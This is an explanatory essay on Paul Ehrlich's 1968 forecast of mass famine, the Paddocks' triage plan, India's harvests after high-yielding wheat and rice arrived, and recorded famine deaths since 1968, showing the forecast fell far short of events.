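# The famine forecast in Paul Ehrlich's The Population Bomb and what happened instead

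## What the Paddocks and Ehrlich predicted, 1967–1968

In *The Population Bomb*, a short paperback published in May 1968, the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Ehrlich taught at Stanford University and was known among biologists for his work on butterflies. He and his wife Anne drafted the book from his lecture notes in about three weeks, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. Only his name went on the cover because the publisher thought a single author would get more attention. The book sold millions of copies. In 1967, the brothers William and Paul Paddock had made much the same forecast in *Famine 1975!*, and Ehrlich borrowed their plan for deciding which hungry countries should get American grain.

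The forecast was of famine, an episode of mass death from starvation. Chronic undernourishment was already killing millions of people a year in 1968, often through diseases that a well-fed child would survive. Ehrlich called both starvation, so it takes some care to tell what he thought would be new.

### People and grain in the mid-1960s

About 3.5 billion people were alive in 1968. Ehrlich estimated that this number would double in 37 years (p. 18), and a late footnote lowered the estimate to 35.

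A population grows like savings at compound interest, so its doubling time follows from its growth rate. With a birth rate of 30 per 1,000 people a year and a crude death rate (deaths per 1,000 people per year) of 10, a population without migration grows by 20 per 1,000, or 2% a year. The added people have children too, so each year's 2% is 2% of a larger number, and after T years the population is 1.02^T times its starting size. Setting 1.02^T equal to 2 gives T = ln 2 / ln 1.02, which is 35 years. Doubling would take 50 years if each year added only 20 people to the original 1,000. For small rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good approximation of the doubling time. A world of 3.5 billion growing at 2% gains 70 million people a year, the increase Ehrlich gave for 1966.

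Poor countries were growing faster than that, with doubling times of roughly 20 to 35 years, largely because their death rates had fallen. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, the death rate fell from 22 per 1,000 people in 1945 to 10 in 1954, mostly because DDT had controlled malaria. Since about 40% of people in poor countries were under 15, the number of potential parents would rise for years even if families got smaller. This is one reason Ehrlich thought birth control could not avert famine in the 1970s, though he wanted it for the longer term.

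Food production in these countries kept up with population until about 1958. Then they began to import large amounts of grain, and in 1965 and 1966 harvests failed. Ehrlich cited the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization for the claim that those two years wiped out the advances of the previous decade (p. 38). Only ten countries exported more food than they imported in 1966, and the United States grew more than half of the surplus. It sent a quarter of its wheat crop to India that year under its food aid law, Public Law 480. Good weather in 1967 was expected to raise food production per person by 5 or 6%, still short of the 1964 level.

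### *Famine 1975!* and triage

William Paddock was an agronomist and Paul a retired State Department official. Bruce Trumbo summarized their argument in a 1969 review, *A Matter of Fertility*. They argued that farming in the poor countries was standing still while populations exploded. By 1975 several of these countries would be in a food crisis and unable to afford the imports they needed, so only charity could feed them. That charity would have to be wheat, which only the United States, Canada, Australia and Argentina had in significant amounts, and only the United States had a history of giving it away. Even with all its land under cultivation, the United States could not grow enough to keep everyone alive, so it would have to choose whom to feed.

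According to the World Socialist Movement's *Book Review: Threat of Famine* (October 1968), the Paddocks accepted that poor countries could grow far more food and have far fewer children. Japan had cut its birth rate, but the Paddocks thought there was no time left to prevent famine this way.

The Paddocks proposed choosing which countries to help by triage, a practice from military medicine. When the wounded overwhelm a field hospital, doctors treat only those whom prompt care can save, passing over those who will die regardless and those who will live without help. The Paddocks invited readers to sort seven countries this way and printed their own answers. They judged that India, Egypt and Haiti could not be saved, that Libya and the Gambia were "walking wounded" who would get through without aid, and that Pakistan and Tunisia should receive food. The full list comes from The PorPor Books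 Blog, a weak source, but Trumbo confirms the placing of India and Pakistan, and Ehrlich confirms those two and Libya.

Their reasons varied. Libya had oil and could pay for imports. Pakistan and Tunisia had made some effort at population control and had governments the brothers thought sound. Rescuing Egypt, India or Haiti would leave little grain for anyone else. The Paddocks also listed six other factors, including a country's military value to the United States, and Trumbo could not tell whether India had failed on these factors or on its numbers alone. Politics seems to have counted against Egypt. In *On the Survival of People and Nations*, the philosopher Ernest Partridge (1980) quotes the brothers complaining that President Nasser did everything he could to thwart American policy.

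Pakistan also had the advantage of new wheat that the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug was helping to introduce. In another passage that Partridge quotes, the Paddocks wrote that officials who distrusted Borlaug had changed their minds or moved to other posts, and that overall progress was assured. So the Paddocks knew about the new seed but did not think it could rescue India, which was also planting improved Mexican wheat.

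Trumbo, a statistician, found the Paddocks' handling of figures poor. One diagram sets a steeply rising line for population beside a line for food per person, which already accounts for population, so the reader in effect counts population growth twice. The food line also plunges after 1965 for no good reason. He doubted that Canada, Australia and Argentina would keep refusing to give grain away as a worldwide famine approached, and he noted that the Paddocks never defined "survival". Still, he did not think the forecast silly, and wrote that the data on food and population needed little manipulation to look very bad.

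Partridge criticized the comparison of nations to wounded soldiers, who either live or die. A nation is millions of people, some of whom eat well during a famine, so its "survival" is a matter of degree. Nations also change. The Paddocks had defined the hopeless cases as countries whose population growth had outpaced their farming potential and which also had "inadequate leadership", as though leadership were fixed. In the same book they praised the Philippines as Asia's freest democracy under Ferdinand Marcos, who declared martial law five years later. I find this objection the most damaging, because a verdict on a country's agriculture might need revising after two or three harvests, while a doctor's verdict on a dying man seldom does.

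### What Ehrlich predicted in his own voice

The prologue of *The Population Bomb* begins, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any crash programmes started at that point, and that nothing could prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate". He said dramatic efforts to grow more food could save many lives, but only as a stay of execution.

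Ehrlich put current deaths from starvation at a minimum of 3.5 million a year (p. 17), though he admitted that the number was open to debate. "Hundreds of millions" of deaths over ten years means at least 200 million, or 20 million a year, nearly six times as many. In a world of 3.5 to 4 billion people, the additional deaths would raise the crude death rate by four or five per 1,000. By 1980 anyone could check that against the world's mortality figures.

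Later in the book, Ehrlich's forecasts were less definite. On page 36 he expected large-scale famines in "the next decade or so" and said that their exact scale was difficult to guess, then added, "But there will be famines." On pages 44 and 45 he wrote that if the optimists were right, the present level of misery would last perhaps two more decades. If the pessimists were right, massive famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's". He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists and advised planning as if they were correct. This position is much more defensible than the prologue's, and Ehrlich never reconciled the two. He also didn't show how he had arrived at "hundreds of millions". The closest the book comes to an estimate is a letter in the appendix, in which John Hendrickson tells the head of his church that 500 million deaths is a reasonable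 guess if disaster finally moves governments to act.

### The forecasts he borrowed

For his forecast about India, Ehrlich relied on two other people. One was Raymond Ewell, who called himself an old India hand. In November 1967, Ewell told a meeting of American chemical manufacturers that India would add 200 million people in thirteen years, and that he did not "see how they can possibly feed two hundred million more people" by 1980. Ehrlich printed this line on page 40 in quotation marks, with a footnote, but many later accounts attribute it to Ehrlich himself. Ewell thought India could feed that many more people by 2000, and maybe even by 1990, but that it needed time to learn new techniques.

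The economist Louis Bean made the other forecast at a conference in Washington in February 1968. From eighteen years of Indian harvests, he concluded that the current grain crop of about 93 to 95 million tons was "at a maximum level". He gave odds of two to one that production would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two to three years, which left one chance in three that it would not. Indian harvests soon exceeded 96 million tons.

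Ehrlich agreed with both men. He asked whether Ewell was a lone pessimist and answered "Not at all". He added that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971, "if ever". Madan Kaul, an Indian diplomat, had hoped it would be, which Ehrlich called a fantasy (p. 39).

### The three scenarios

Pages 72 to 80 hold three scenarios, invented sequences of events that Ehrlich offered as an aid to thought. In one, famine and food riots in China feed a war in Thailand, the United States uses tactical nuclear weapons, and fallout from Chinese bombs set off at sea kills more than 100 million Americans in 1973. Another has famines sweeping Asia, Africa and South America through the 1970s, India breaking up into starving statelets, and a nuclear war around 1980 that leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. In the one he called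 cheerful, the United States cuts off food to India and Egypt in 1974, the pope accepts contraception, and the "major die-back" is over by 1985. Perhaps half a billion people starve. (He made that a fifth of the world's population, though on page 71 he had correctly made 500 million one person in seven.)

Ehrlich told readers that his three scenarios were "just possibilities, not predictions" and that none would come true as stated, but he added in the same sentence that they describe "the kinds of disasters that will occur". He later complained to Smithsonian magazine that people kept quoting the scenarios as predictions. His complaint is fair about the wars and plagues but not about the famines. Mass starvation happens in all three scenarios, including the one he challenged readers to improve on, and he also predicted famine on the book's opening page, outside any scenario.

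### Why he discounted the new grains

Ehrlich knew about the high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice, which plant breeders had developed to give much more grain when well fertilised and watered. On pages 105 and 106 he called them the current programme "with highest potential for reducing the scale of the coming famines". He thought little of the alternatives. He argued that most unfarmed land was unfarmed for good reason, that nobody knew how to farm the open sea, and that by 1984 the world's desalination plants would supply at most a thirtieth of the water the United States would need. He thought the new grains could at least double yields under proper conditions, and that new rice might raise yields in poor countries from 1,000–1,500 pounds an acre towards the 4,000–6,000 that American and Japanese farmers got.

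Ehrlich took his figures on the spread of the new varieties from Lester Brown, who ran the International Agricultural Development Service, a US government agency. Brown estimated that farmers had planted 16 million acres with them in the 1967–68 crop year and thought the area might double the following year. As obstacles, he listed the limited supply of suitable irrigated land and the fact that the early adopters were larger farmers with irrigation and credit. Rising output might also push prices down and remove the incentive to plant, and he expected some farmers to go back to their old seed. Brown was still extremely enthusiastic, and Ehrlich wrote "I hope he is right" about Brown's hope for an agricultural revolution in Asia.

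Ehrlich added biological cautions to Brown's. William Paddock, a plant pathologist by training, had warned that India was switching to Mexican wheat after very little testing, and that a change in the weather might favour some unknown disease. Ehrlich also argued that dense stands of a single crop invite pests, and that using more pesticide would cause further damage. He expected it to be a few years before anyone could judge the long-term value of the seeds, and until then "we would be wise to accept the more pessimistic estimates" (p. 108). His underlying argument was that if population keeps doubling, any gain in yield only postpones food shortages.

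These were respectable reasons for caution in April 1968, but they do not support the prologue's claim that no programme would prevent hundreds of millions of deaths. Ehrlich conceded on page 39 that nobody could yet evaluate the true potential of the new wheat and rice. Since he could not say how well the most promising programme would work, he could not know that every programme would fail to prevent those deaths. The argument from compound growth is sound over a century, but it does not show what would happen in the 1970s, because a doubling of yields might delay famine by a generation.

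### Cutting off aid, and the wager

Ehrlich saw "no rational choice except to adopt some form of the Paddocks' strategy" for distributing food (p. 161). If India was beyond help, as the Paddocks said it probably was, he thought it should get no more food. He extended their strategy into a plan for rich countries to rehabilitate selected areas of poor ones, with population control as the condition and barriers to migration to keep hungry neighbours from swamping the aided areas. Under this plan, West Pakistan might receive aid while East Pakistan might not.

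Ehrlich was also willing to use force to limit births. An Indian official, Sripati Chandrasekhar, had proposed compulsory sterilisation for men with three or more children. Ehrlich thought the United States should have pressed India to carry out the plan and sent helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors. He wrote, "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause" (p. 166), although eighty pages earlier he had explained why such a scheme would be extremely difficult to organise. For Americans, he preferred taxes on children and prizes for childless couples. He considered putting sterilants in the water supply but set the idea aside because no suitable chemical existed and he thought society would probably dissolve before it could be done (pp. 135–138).

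In the two-page last chapter, "What if I'm Wrong?", Ehrlich wrote that he thought this highly unlikely, but he offered a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe bet because a believer loses nothing if there is no God. "If I'm right, we will save the world," he wrote. If he was wrong, people would still be "better fed, better housed, and happier". If the world later turned out to have room for more people, he argued, it could easily produce them.

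Ehrlich's claim that nothing would be lost if his forecast was wrong holds fairly well for part of his programme, since contraception for those who want it, research on tropical farming and cleaner rivers are worth having whether or not famine is coming. The claim fails for triage. The nine million tons of wheat that the United States shipped to India in 1966 would give about 50 million people a pound of grain a day for a year. If India was beyond saving, sending that grain elsewhere might have fed other people. But triage would have done the most harm if the forecast was wrong, because Indians who could have been saved would have died.

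Compulsory sterilisation also fails the test. Ehrlich described vasectomy as irreversible (p. 138), and by that account a man forcibly sterilised by the state would not regain his fertility when the forecast turned out wrong. A population can recover its numbers in a few generations, but the people who went without food or children would not live to benefit.

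## High-yielding wheat and rice, and India's harvests

When *The Population Bomb* appeared in May 1968, Indian farmers were finishing a wheat harvest of 16.5 million tons, a third larger than their previous record. Rain had returned after two years of drought, the government was paying more for wheat, and some farmers had planted a new short-stemmed wheat from Mexico. Historians disagree about how much of the recovery was due to the new wheat.

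### Breeding short wheat and short rice

In 1943 the Mexican government and the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, began a joint programme to raise Mexico's harvests. The country was importing more than half its wheat, and its farmers got only 750 kilograms per hectare, as Borlaug (1970) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity*. Borlaug joined in 1944. His first problem was rust, a fungal disease that had devastated Mexico's new wheat varieties three years in a row from 1939, according to the Indian news site The Wire.

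Wheat pollinates itself, so to cross two varieties a breeder has to remove the male parts from each flower by hand and bring in pollen from the other variety. Borlaug's team made 6,000 crosses in nine years and searched the fields for plants that stayed free of rust.

A new cross takes several generations to breed true. Wheat normally gives one generation a year, but Borlaug grew two to save time. His team sowed in autumn near sea level in Sonora, in the north, and again in summer near Toluca, 2,500 metres up and ten degrees of latitude further south. Many wheats flower only as the days lengthen. The days were getting shorter after one sowing and longer after the other, so plants that depended on day length did badly at one of the sites and were dropped from the breeding. The surviving wheats flowered whatever the day length and resisted a broad range of diseases. Borlaug thought that moving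 them to India and Pakistan would have been impossible without these traits.

The Mexican wheats reached a limit at about 4.5 tons per hectare. Nitrogen fertiliser gives a tall wheat plant a heavier head, until the stem can no longer hold it up and the plant falls over. A fallen crop rots and is hard to cut, so adding more fertiliser stops being worthwhile. In 1954 the team began crossing its wheats with Norin 10, an extremely short Japanese variety. The new semi-dwarf wheats reached Mexican farmers in 1961 and could yield nine tons per hectare under ideal conditions. They could hold up a heavy head and put less of their growth into straw. By Borlaug's figures, a kilogram of nitrogen added 10 kilograms of grain to a tall variety and 20 to 25 to a short one. With enough water, 100 kilograms of nitrogen on a hectare would therefore add about one ton of grain with the old seed and two tons or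 more with the new.

Tall rice has the same weakness. The International Rice Research Institute, founded in the Philippines in 1960, crossed a tall Indonesian rice with a short one from Taiwan and released the result, IR8, in 1966. It was among the institute's first crosses, according to Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) in *Two Blades of Grass*. India's national rice programme was making a few dozen crosses a year around 1960, while the institute averaged more than 2,500 a year in its early years. IR8 did very well in West Pakistan but was poorly suited to India's monsoon conditions, and rice accounted for only a small part of India's gains up to 1970.

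### Drought, American grain and Mexican seed

In the early 1960s the Indian government put industry ahead of farming and capped food prices to help people in the cities. The caps left farmers too little money to modernise, according to The Packer's *How an American With a Knack for Math Saved India From Famine*. Then drought ruined the harvests of 1965–66 and 1966–67.

Lester Brown, whose figures Ehrlich later relied on, was in New Delhi in the autumn of 1965 to review India's farm plan. The newspapers were full of reports of local droughts. The head of Esso in India told him that farmers had bought twice as much diesel as the year before to run their irrigation pumps, and an embassy official had cancelled his duck-hunting trip because the lake was dry. Brown forecast a harvest at least 10 million tons short of the 95 million the government thought the country needed. The official figure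 for that year's harvest is 72 million tons.

President Lyndon Johnson sent the grain and used it as leverage. He required India to replace its price ceilings with price floors and let private companies build fertiliser plants, and he personally controlled the release of the ships. According to The Wire, the Americans slowed the shipments after India condemned the bombing of North Vietnam. India's net grain imports still came to 10.3 million tons in 1966, a seventh of all the grain available in the country, and 8.7 million in 1967, by the Government of India's figures. The Paddocks proposed to stop this aid.

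Johnson's pressure cannot fully explain India's change of course. Indian scientists had begun testing Mexican wheat in 1963, two years before the drought, and the agriculture minister, C. Subramaniam, championed the seed and a new policy of farm price supports. India imported 250 tons of Mexican seed in 1965 and 18,000 tons in 1966. At the usual rate of about 100 kilograms per hectare, 18,000 tons would sow little more than 1% of India's wheat land. But a good wheat crop yields at least twenty times the seed sown, so a single harvest could provide enough seed for several million hectares. By 1969–70, Mexican varieties and their descendants covered 35% of India's 14 million hectares of wheat.

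Farmers also needed fertiliser and water. Borlaug reported that India's consumption of nitrogen fertiliser rose from 538,000 tons in 1964–65 to 1.2 million in 1969–70, and that farmers sank about 70,000 private tube-wells (narrow boreholes with pumps) that season, enough to water 1.4 million hectares. He put a farmer's net income at $162 per hectare with the new wheat and the recommended methods, compared with $37 with local varieties. This difference explains much of why the new wheat spread so fast.

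William Paddock had feared that the imported wheat would fall to an unknown disease. According to Borlaug, it resisted more diseases than the Indian types it replaced, and Indian breeders were soon crossing it with local wheats to diversify the resistance. Borlaug still considered disease a danger. In the summer of 1970, a leaf blight had unexpectedly destroyed maize over vast areas of the United States.

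### India's harvests, and how Bean and Ewell did

The Reserve Bank of India's *Agricultural Production* (2015) gives the official series. "Foodgrains" are cereals plus pulses, such as chickpeas and lentils. In a crop year such as 2025–26, farmers harvest the wheat in the spring of the second year. The figures for 2025–26 come from IANS's *India registers record foodgrain production of 378.53 million tonnes in 2025-26* (2026), which reported the government's final estimates of 26 November 2026.

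| Crop year | Wheat | Rice | Pulses | All foodgrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–65 | 12.3 | 39.3 | 12.4 | 89.4 |
| 1965–66 | 10.4 | 30.6 | 9.9 | 72.4 |
| 1966–67 | 11.4 | 30.4 | 8.4 | 74.2 |
| 1967–68 | 16.5 | 37.6 | 12.1 | 95.1 |
| 1968–69 | 18.7 | 39.8 | 10.4 | 94.0 |
| 1969–70 | 20.1 | 40.4 | 11.7 | 99.5 |
| 1970–71 | 23.8 | 42.2 | 11.8 | 108.4 |
| 1971–72 | 26.4 | 43.1 | 11.1 | 105.2 |
| 1972–73 | 24.7 | 39.2 | 9.9 | 97.0 |
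| 1973–74 | 21.8 | 44.1 | 10.0 | 104.7 |
| 1974–75 | 24.1 | 39.6 | 10.0 | 99.8 |
| 1975–76 | 28.8 | 48.7 | 13.0 | 121.0 |
| 1976–77 | 29.0 | 41.9 | 11.4 | 111.2 |
| 1977–78 | 31.8 | 52.7 | 12.0 | 126.4 |
| 1978–79 | 35.5 | 53.8 | 12.2 | 131.9 |
| 1979–80 | 31.8 | 42.3 | 8.6 | 109.7 |
| 1980–81 | 36.3 | 53.6 | 10.6 | 129.6 |
| 2025–26 | 122.1 | 155.2 | 27.2 | 378.5 |

*Million metric tons*

Louis Bean's range of 88 to 96 million tons held for one harvest, in 1968–69. The next two were 99.5 and 108.4 million tons, and no Indian harvest since has fallen below 97 million. He had given only two-to-one odds on the range, so it was a smaller mistake than his talk of a maximum. Indian grain output had been growing by 2.8% a year before the new seeds, and even at that rate it would have passed 100 million tons, above his range, by 1969–70.

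Optimistic forecasts were wrong too. The USDA Economic Research Service's *New Technology in India's Agriculture* projected 144 million tons for 1980, some 14 million more than India harvested even in the good year of 1980–81. In his lecture, Borlaug quoted an Indian target of 129 million tons of cereals, which accompanied fertiliser plans for 1973–74, but farmers grew only 95 million tons that year.

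Raymond Ewell claimed in 1967 that India could not feed another 200 million people by 1980. The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* reports that the population grew from 548 million to 683 million between the 1971 and 1981 censuses. Interpolating between the slightly higher mid-year figures in the Government of India's *Economic Survey 2017-18* gives about 505 million people in 1967 and 673 million in 1980. So India had added nearly 170 million people by 1980, and had added 200 million by around 1982.

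India fed its larger population about as well as before, which was not very well. According to the same survey, the grain available per person was 469 grams a day in 1961, 469 in 1971 and 455 in 1981, while net cereal imports fell from 3.5 million tons to 2.0 million and then to 0.5 million. Less was available in 1980 because drought had cut the previous harvest by a sixth. The government deducts an eighth of each harvest for seed, animal feed and waste. Before imports and stocks, the remainder came to about 390 grams per person a day in 1980, up from about 350 in 1966, when India had 180 million fewer people. Ewell was wrong if he meant that India could not keep so many people supplied even at the old level, but he had a point if he meant that it could not feed them properly.

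The diplomat Madan Kaul hoped India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971, which Ehrlich called a fantasy. India fell short that year by about 2% of its cereal supply. By 1991 it was exporting more cereals than it imported.

### The case against a revolution

Wheat output tripled between 1964–65 and 1980–81, but wheat was a small part of what Indians ate. Total foodgrain output rose by 45% over the same period, or about 2.4% a year. Glenn Davis Stone of Sweet Briar College has built a revisionist case on this gap between wheat and total foodgrain growth. Stone's *Historians rethink the Green Revolution* (2019) puts annual growth in total foodgrain output at 2.8% before the Green Revolution and 1.9% during it. Growth in the output of rice, the most important food crop, slowed from 3.5% to 1.9%.

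Stone made the wider argument in *The Green Revolution is a Warning, not a Blueprint* (The India Forum, 2023). On his account, India imported wheat in the 1960s because of its policies rather than the size of its population. It favoured heavy industry, accepted surplus American grain as cheap food for urban workers, and urged farmers to grow export crops, so they switched millions of acres from rice to jute. Drought then made matters much worse. When the rain returned and the government raised the price of wheat, farmers planted more wheat and less of other crops. Stone doubts that India grew any more food with the new seeds than it would have without them.

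The official series supports a good part of this. Pulses, a main source of protein for poor Indians, fell from 69 grams per person a day in 1961 to 38 in 1981, and the pulse harvest of 1980–81 was smaller than that of 1964–65, although the population was much larger. The growth rates are less reliable because they depend heavily on the years chosen. Measured from 1967–68, total output grew by 3.0% a year to 1978–79 but by only 1.2% a year to the drought harvest of 1979–80. Between the good harvests of 1964–65 and 1978–79, it grew by 2.8% a year, the same as the old rate. In 2023 Stone wrote that growth had resumed at its previous rate, a milder claim than his 2019 figures implied. Either way, growth in total output did not speed up in the 1970s.

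The seeds may still have made a difference. Stone's conclusion assumes that the old growth rate would have continued without them, but there was little new land left to plough. According to Food and Agriculture Organization figures cited by The Wire, India's grain output rose from 87 million tons in 1961 to 231 million in 2001 while the area under grain grew by only 8%, so nearly all of the increase had to come from higher yields.

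Prices alone do not explain the wheat harvests either. In 1969–70 India harvested 20 million tons from 14 million hectares, or about 1.4 tons per hectare, and Borlaug said that most farmers had previously expected about one. A better price gives farmers a reason to buy fertiliser, but how much grain they get from it depends on the plant. Stone is correct that the Mexican wheats were inherently no more productive than many Indian ones and only responded better to heavy doses of fertiliser, but Borlaug had bred them to respond that way.

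*How India's Green Revolution Really Happened*, a review in The Wire, describes a history by Kumar in which Punjab and western Uttar Pradesh already had canals, improved seed and farmers who owned their land before the high-yielding seed arrived. In Kumar's account, American Cold War interests then brought in advisers. Borlaug sought wheats that would grow anywhere. In *Left Behind by the Green Revolution*, a review of a book by Baranski, Saha (2023) reports Baranski's finding that scientists used this ideal of wide adaptation to justify overlooking differences between farms, and that larger farmers gained at the expense of smaller ones.

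### Estimates of a world without the new seeds

Crops and countries got the new varieties at different times, and Gollin, Hansen and Wingender used those differences to estimate the varieties' effect. For each crop, they dated the first release of a high-yielding variety in the developing world. Then, across 90 developing countries, they compared the yields of crops that had such varieties with the yields of crops that did not have them yet. The new varieties raised annual yield growth by as much as 1.3 percentage points in some crops, with the largest gains in wheat and rice, and trends from before the release did not explain the difference. Next, they weighted each crop's gain by its share of a country's farming before the Green Revolution. By this measure, a country that grew mostly wheat received a large boost and one that grew mostly cassava received a small one, regardless of what its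 government did afterwards.

Using this method, Gollin and colleagues estimated that high-yielding varieties raised food-crop yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010. If the varieties had arrived ten years later, income per person in the developing world would have been 17% lower in 2010. If they had never arrived, income might have been half as high, but the researchers warned that this figure is very uncertain and the scenario somewhat implausible.

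This is better evidence than a trend line for one country, and it counts against the view that the seeds did nothing. It is weaker at separating the effect of the seeds from the effects of other changes that came with them. If governments tended to support the price of wheat and subsidise fertiliser just as the new wheat arrived, as India's did, some of the 44% is due to those policies. The 44% is also an average over 90 countries, so India may have gained more or less.

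*Economic Consequences of Crop Genetic Improvement Programmes* (2003) instead uses a computer model of world food markets to estimate what prices, production, consumption and trade would have been in 2000 if poor countries had received no improved crops after 1965 while rich countries kept theirs. In such a model, a missing harvest raises prices, which leads poor people to eat less and farmers elsewhere to plant more, so the loss of food is smaller than the amount the new varieties produced.

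According to Mantell (2003), Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin wrote in *Science* that it was unclear what alternative would have met the needs of a fast-growing population with less environmental harm. A critic at IATP, an American farm policy institute, objects that failing to imagine an alternative is not evidence, and denies that the Green Revolution was a primary cause of the fall in hunger. The objection has some force against Evenson and Gollin's statement, but the comparison of crops by release date does not depend on whether anyone can imagine an alternative.

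### A billion lives

CIMMYT, the wheat and maize institute that grew out of the Mexican programme, writes that Borlaug became known as "the man who saved one billion lives" when he received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970. The Nobel committee said that he had "helped to provide bread for a hungry world" but gave no such number. Borlaug called himself one member of a vast team. Econlib (2014) praises him but calls the billion an exaggeration.

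A rough calculation for India suggests why. The country grew 24 million tons more wheat in 1980–81 than in 1964–65, enough after the usual deduction to give about 127 million people the average grain ration of the time. The new seed doesn't account for all of that increase, and without the extra wheat most of those people would have eaten less or eaten imported grain, rather than died. A billion people have very likely eaten grain from short-stemmed varieties over the decades, but that doesn't mean these varieties prevented a billion deaths.

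The work of Gollin and colleagues does not support the figure. They estimate that if the high-yielding seeds had come ten years later, the developing world would have had 223 million *more* people in 2010, because poorer families would have had more children. The seeds may well have saved a great many lives, but no good count exists.

### Fertiliser, water and Borlaug's warning

The new wheat made India dependent on inputs it had previously used little of, such as fertiliser. Stone calculates that Indian farmers used 8 kilograms of fertiliser per ton of food in 1965 and 44 in 1980. Combined with the official harvests, his figures imply about 8 kilograms of additional grain for each additional kilogram of fertiliser. This is well below the 20 to 25 kilograms per kilogram of nitrogen that Borlaug gave for the new varieties, though the comparison is rough because fertiliser contains more than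 nitrogen and farmers used some of it on crops such as cotton. India spent $17.3 billion on imported fertiliser in 2022. In Punjab, heavy use of fertiliser and pesticides has contaminated soil and water.

The tube-wells that Borlaug welcomed are also draining India's aquifers, and harvests that depend on falling groundwater cannot continue indefinitely. More than half the country faces high or extremely high water stress, according to World Resources Institute figures that The Packer cites.

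In his Nobel lecture, Borlaug called the Green Revolution "a temporary success in man's war against hunger and deprivation" and a "breathing space". He thought that, if fully carried out, it could provide enough food for three decades, until 2000, but that the gain would not last unless people also curbed population growth. He and Ehrlich largely agreed on this. India's harvest has nearly tripled since 1980–81, while its population has roughly doubled to 1.4 billion.

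Both men assumed that more food could only delay famine while the population kept growing. The finding on births suggests that Borlaug's wheat also helped slow the growth he feared, because families had fewer children where the new seeds raised incomes.

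## Famine deaths since 1968

Famines killed about four million people in the 1970s, according to the most complete list of famines. Ehrlich had predicted hundreds of millions of deaths. The estimate for a single famine may be wrong by a factor of three, but no plausible error would bring the total near his forecast.

### Counting the dead

Most people who die in a famine die of infectious diseases, which spread when people leave home and lack clean water, and which kill the malnourished more easily. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected without the crisis. If the death rate in a region of 10 million people rises from 20 to 35 per 1,000 for a year, there are 150,000 excess deaths. If the normal rate was really 25, there are only 100,000.

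Real disputes over the normal death rate can be much larger. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated that war in the Democratic Republic of Congo caused 2.8 million excess deaths between 2001 and 2007. The Human Security Report put the figure at 863,000, mainly because it assumed more people would have died without the war, according to Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013).

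The World Peace Foundation, a research institute at Tufts University, keeps the main list of famines since 1870. The list covers famines that killed at least 100,000 people, according to *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (de Waal, Hatton and Krifcher, 2025). It includes mass starvation in wars and genocides but leaves out deaths from direct violence and from chronic poverty. De Waal and his colleagues set the threshold that high to keep the work manageable, since a threshold of 10,000 deaths would have made the list many times longer. The list therefore omits severe famines in small populations, such as the 1980 famine in Karamoja, Uganda, which killed up to 21% of the people there but no more than 50,000 in all.

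Estimates of famine deaths in Africa from the 1960s to the 1990s are especially weak. Few researchers studied famine mortality in those decades, and de Waal and colleagues judge that the methods were often no better than those of a century earlier, and sometimes worse. Fighting kept investigators away, and the numbers were political. For Biafra, which tried to secede from Nigeria and starved under blockade, de Waal and colleagues found credible estimates from 600,000 to 2 million deaths and less credible ones from 100,000 to 5 million.

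These gaps matter little for judging Ehrlich's forecast. Raising the 1970s total from 4 million to 200 million would take nearly 2,000 unlisted famines, each with a death toll just under the list's threshold.

### Deaths by decade

The totals below come from the death tolls in the World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2024), with each famine's deaths spread evenly over its years.

| Decade | Deaths (millions) | Without China's famine of 1958–62 | Deadliest famines |
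|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 14.5 | 0.1 | China |
| 1960s | 22.5 | 0.9 | China, Biafra |
| 1970s | 4.2 | 4.2 | Bangladesh, Cambodia, Biafra |
| 1980s | 1.6 | 1.6 | Ethiopia, Mozambique |
| 1990s | 1.0 | 1.0 | North Korea, Somalia |
| 2000s | 0.5 | 0.5 | Congo, Darfur |
| 2010s | 1.0 | 1.0 | Nigeria, Somalia |
| 2020–23 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tigray |

The figure in the last row is probably too low. Our World in Data (2025) counts more than a million famine deaths from 2020 to 2023. The 1970s figure includes half of the deaths in Biafra, and without them it would be 3.3 million.

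China's famine, which followed Mao Zedong's forced collectivisation of farming, was the deadliest in history. The World Peace Foundation puts its toll at 36 million. Our World in Data earlier used a range of 15 to 33 million, while *Famines* (Herre, Samborska and colleagues, 2017) cites the historian Frank Dikötter's figure of 45 million. The famine ended six years before *The Population Bomb* came out, so it cannot count towards the forecast. Ehrlich could not have known its scale, because the Chinese authorities and some Western observers had insisted that there was no famine, and the first systematic estimates relied on population data that China released only in the early 1980s.

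Excluding China, the 1970s were the worst decade in the table. Anyone who predicted in 1968 that there would be more famine than in the years just before was right about the direction, though the rise may be smaller than it appears because the African records are weak. But Ehrlich's minimum of 200 million deaths would have required between five and six famines the size of China's within ten years.

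### The famines nearest the forecast

India had two severe droughts without a famine on the scale Ehrlich expected. The first struck the state of Bihar in 1966–67, while American grain was arriving in record amounts. One disaster database lists 1.5 million deaths from drought in India in 1965, but Our World in Data found nothing to corroborate the figure and left it out. Official statistics show very few excess deaths in Bihar. The demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna thought those statistics were too poor to rule out excess deaths, and the economist Jean Drèze found little evidence for the government's boast that no one had starved.

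The second drought hit Maharashtra, in western India, in 1972–73. The government responded with public works that employed as many as five million people at a time. Drèze concluded that the works had averted famine and that mortality had risen only marginally, if at all. Dyson and Maharatna corrected the death records he had used for unregistered deaths and for the earlier downward trend in mortality, and estimated 130,000 excess deaths. This higher estimate is less than a thousandth of the number of famine deaths Ehrlich forecast worldwide.

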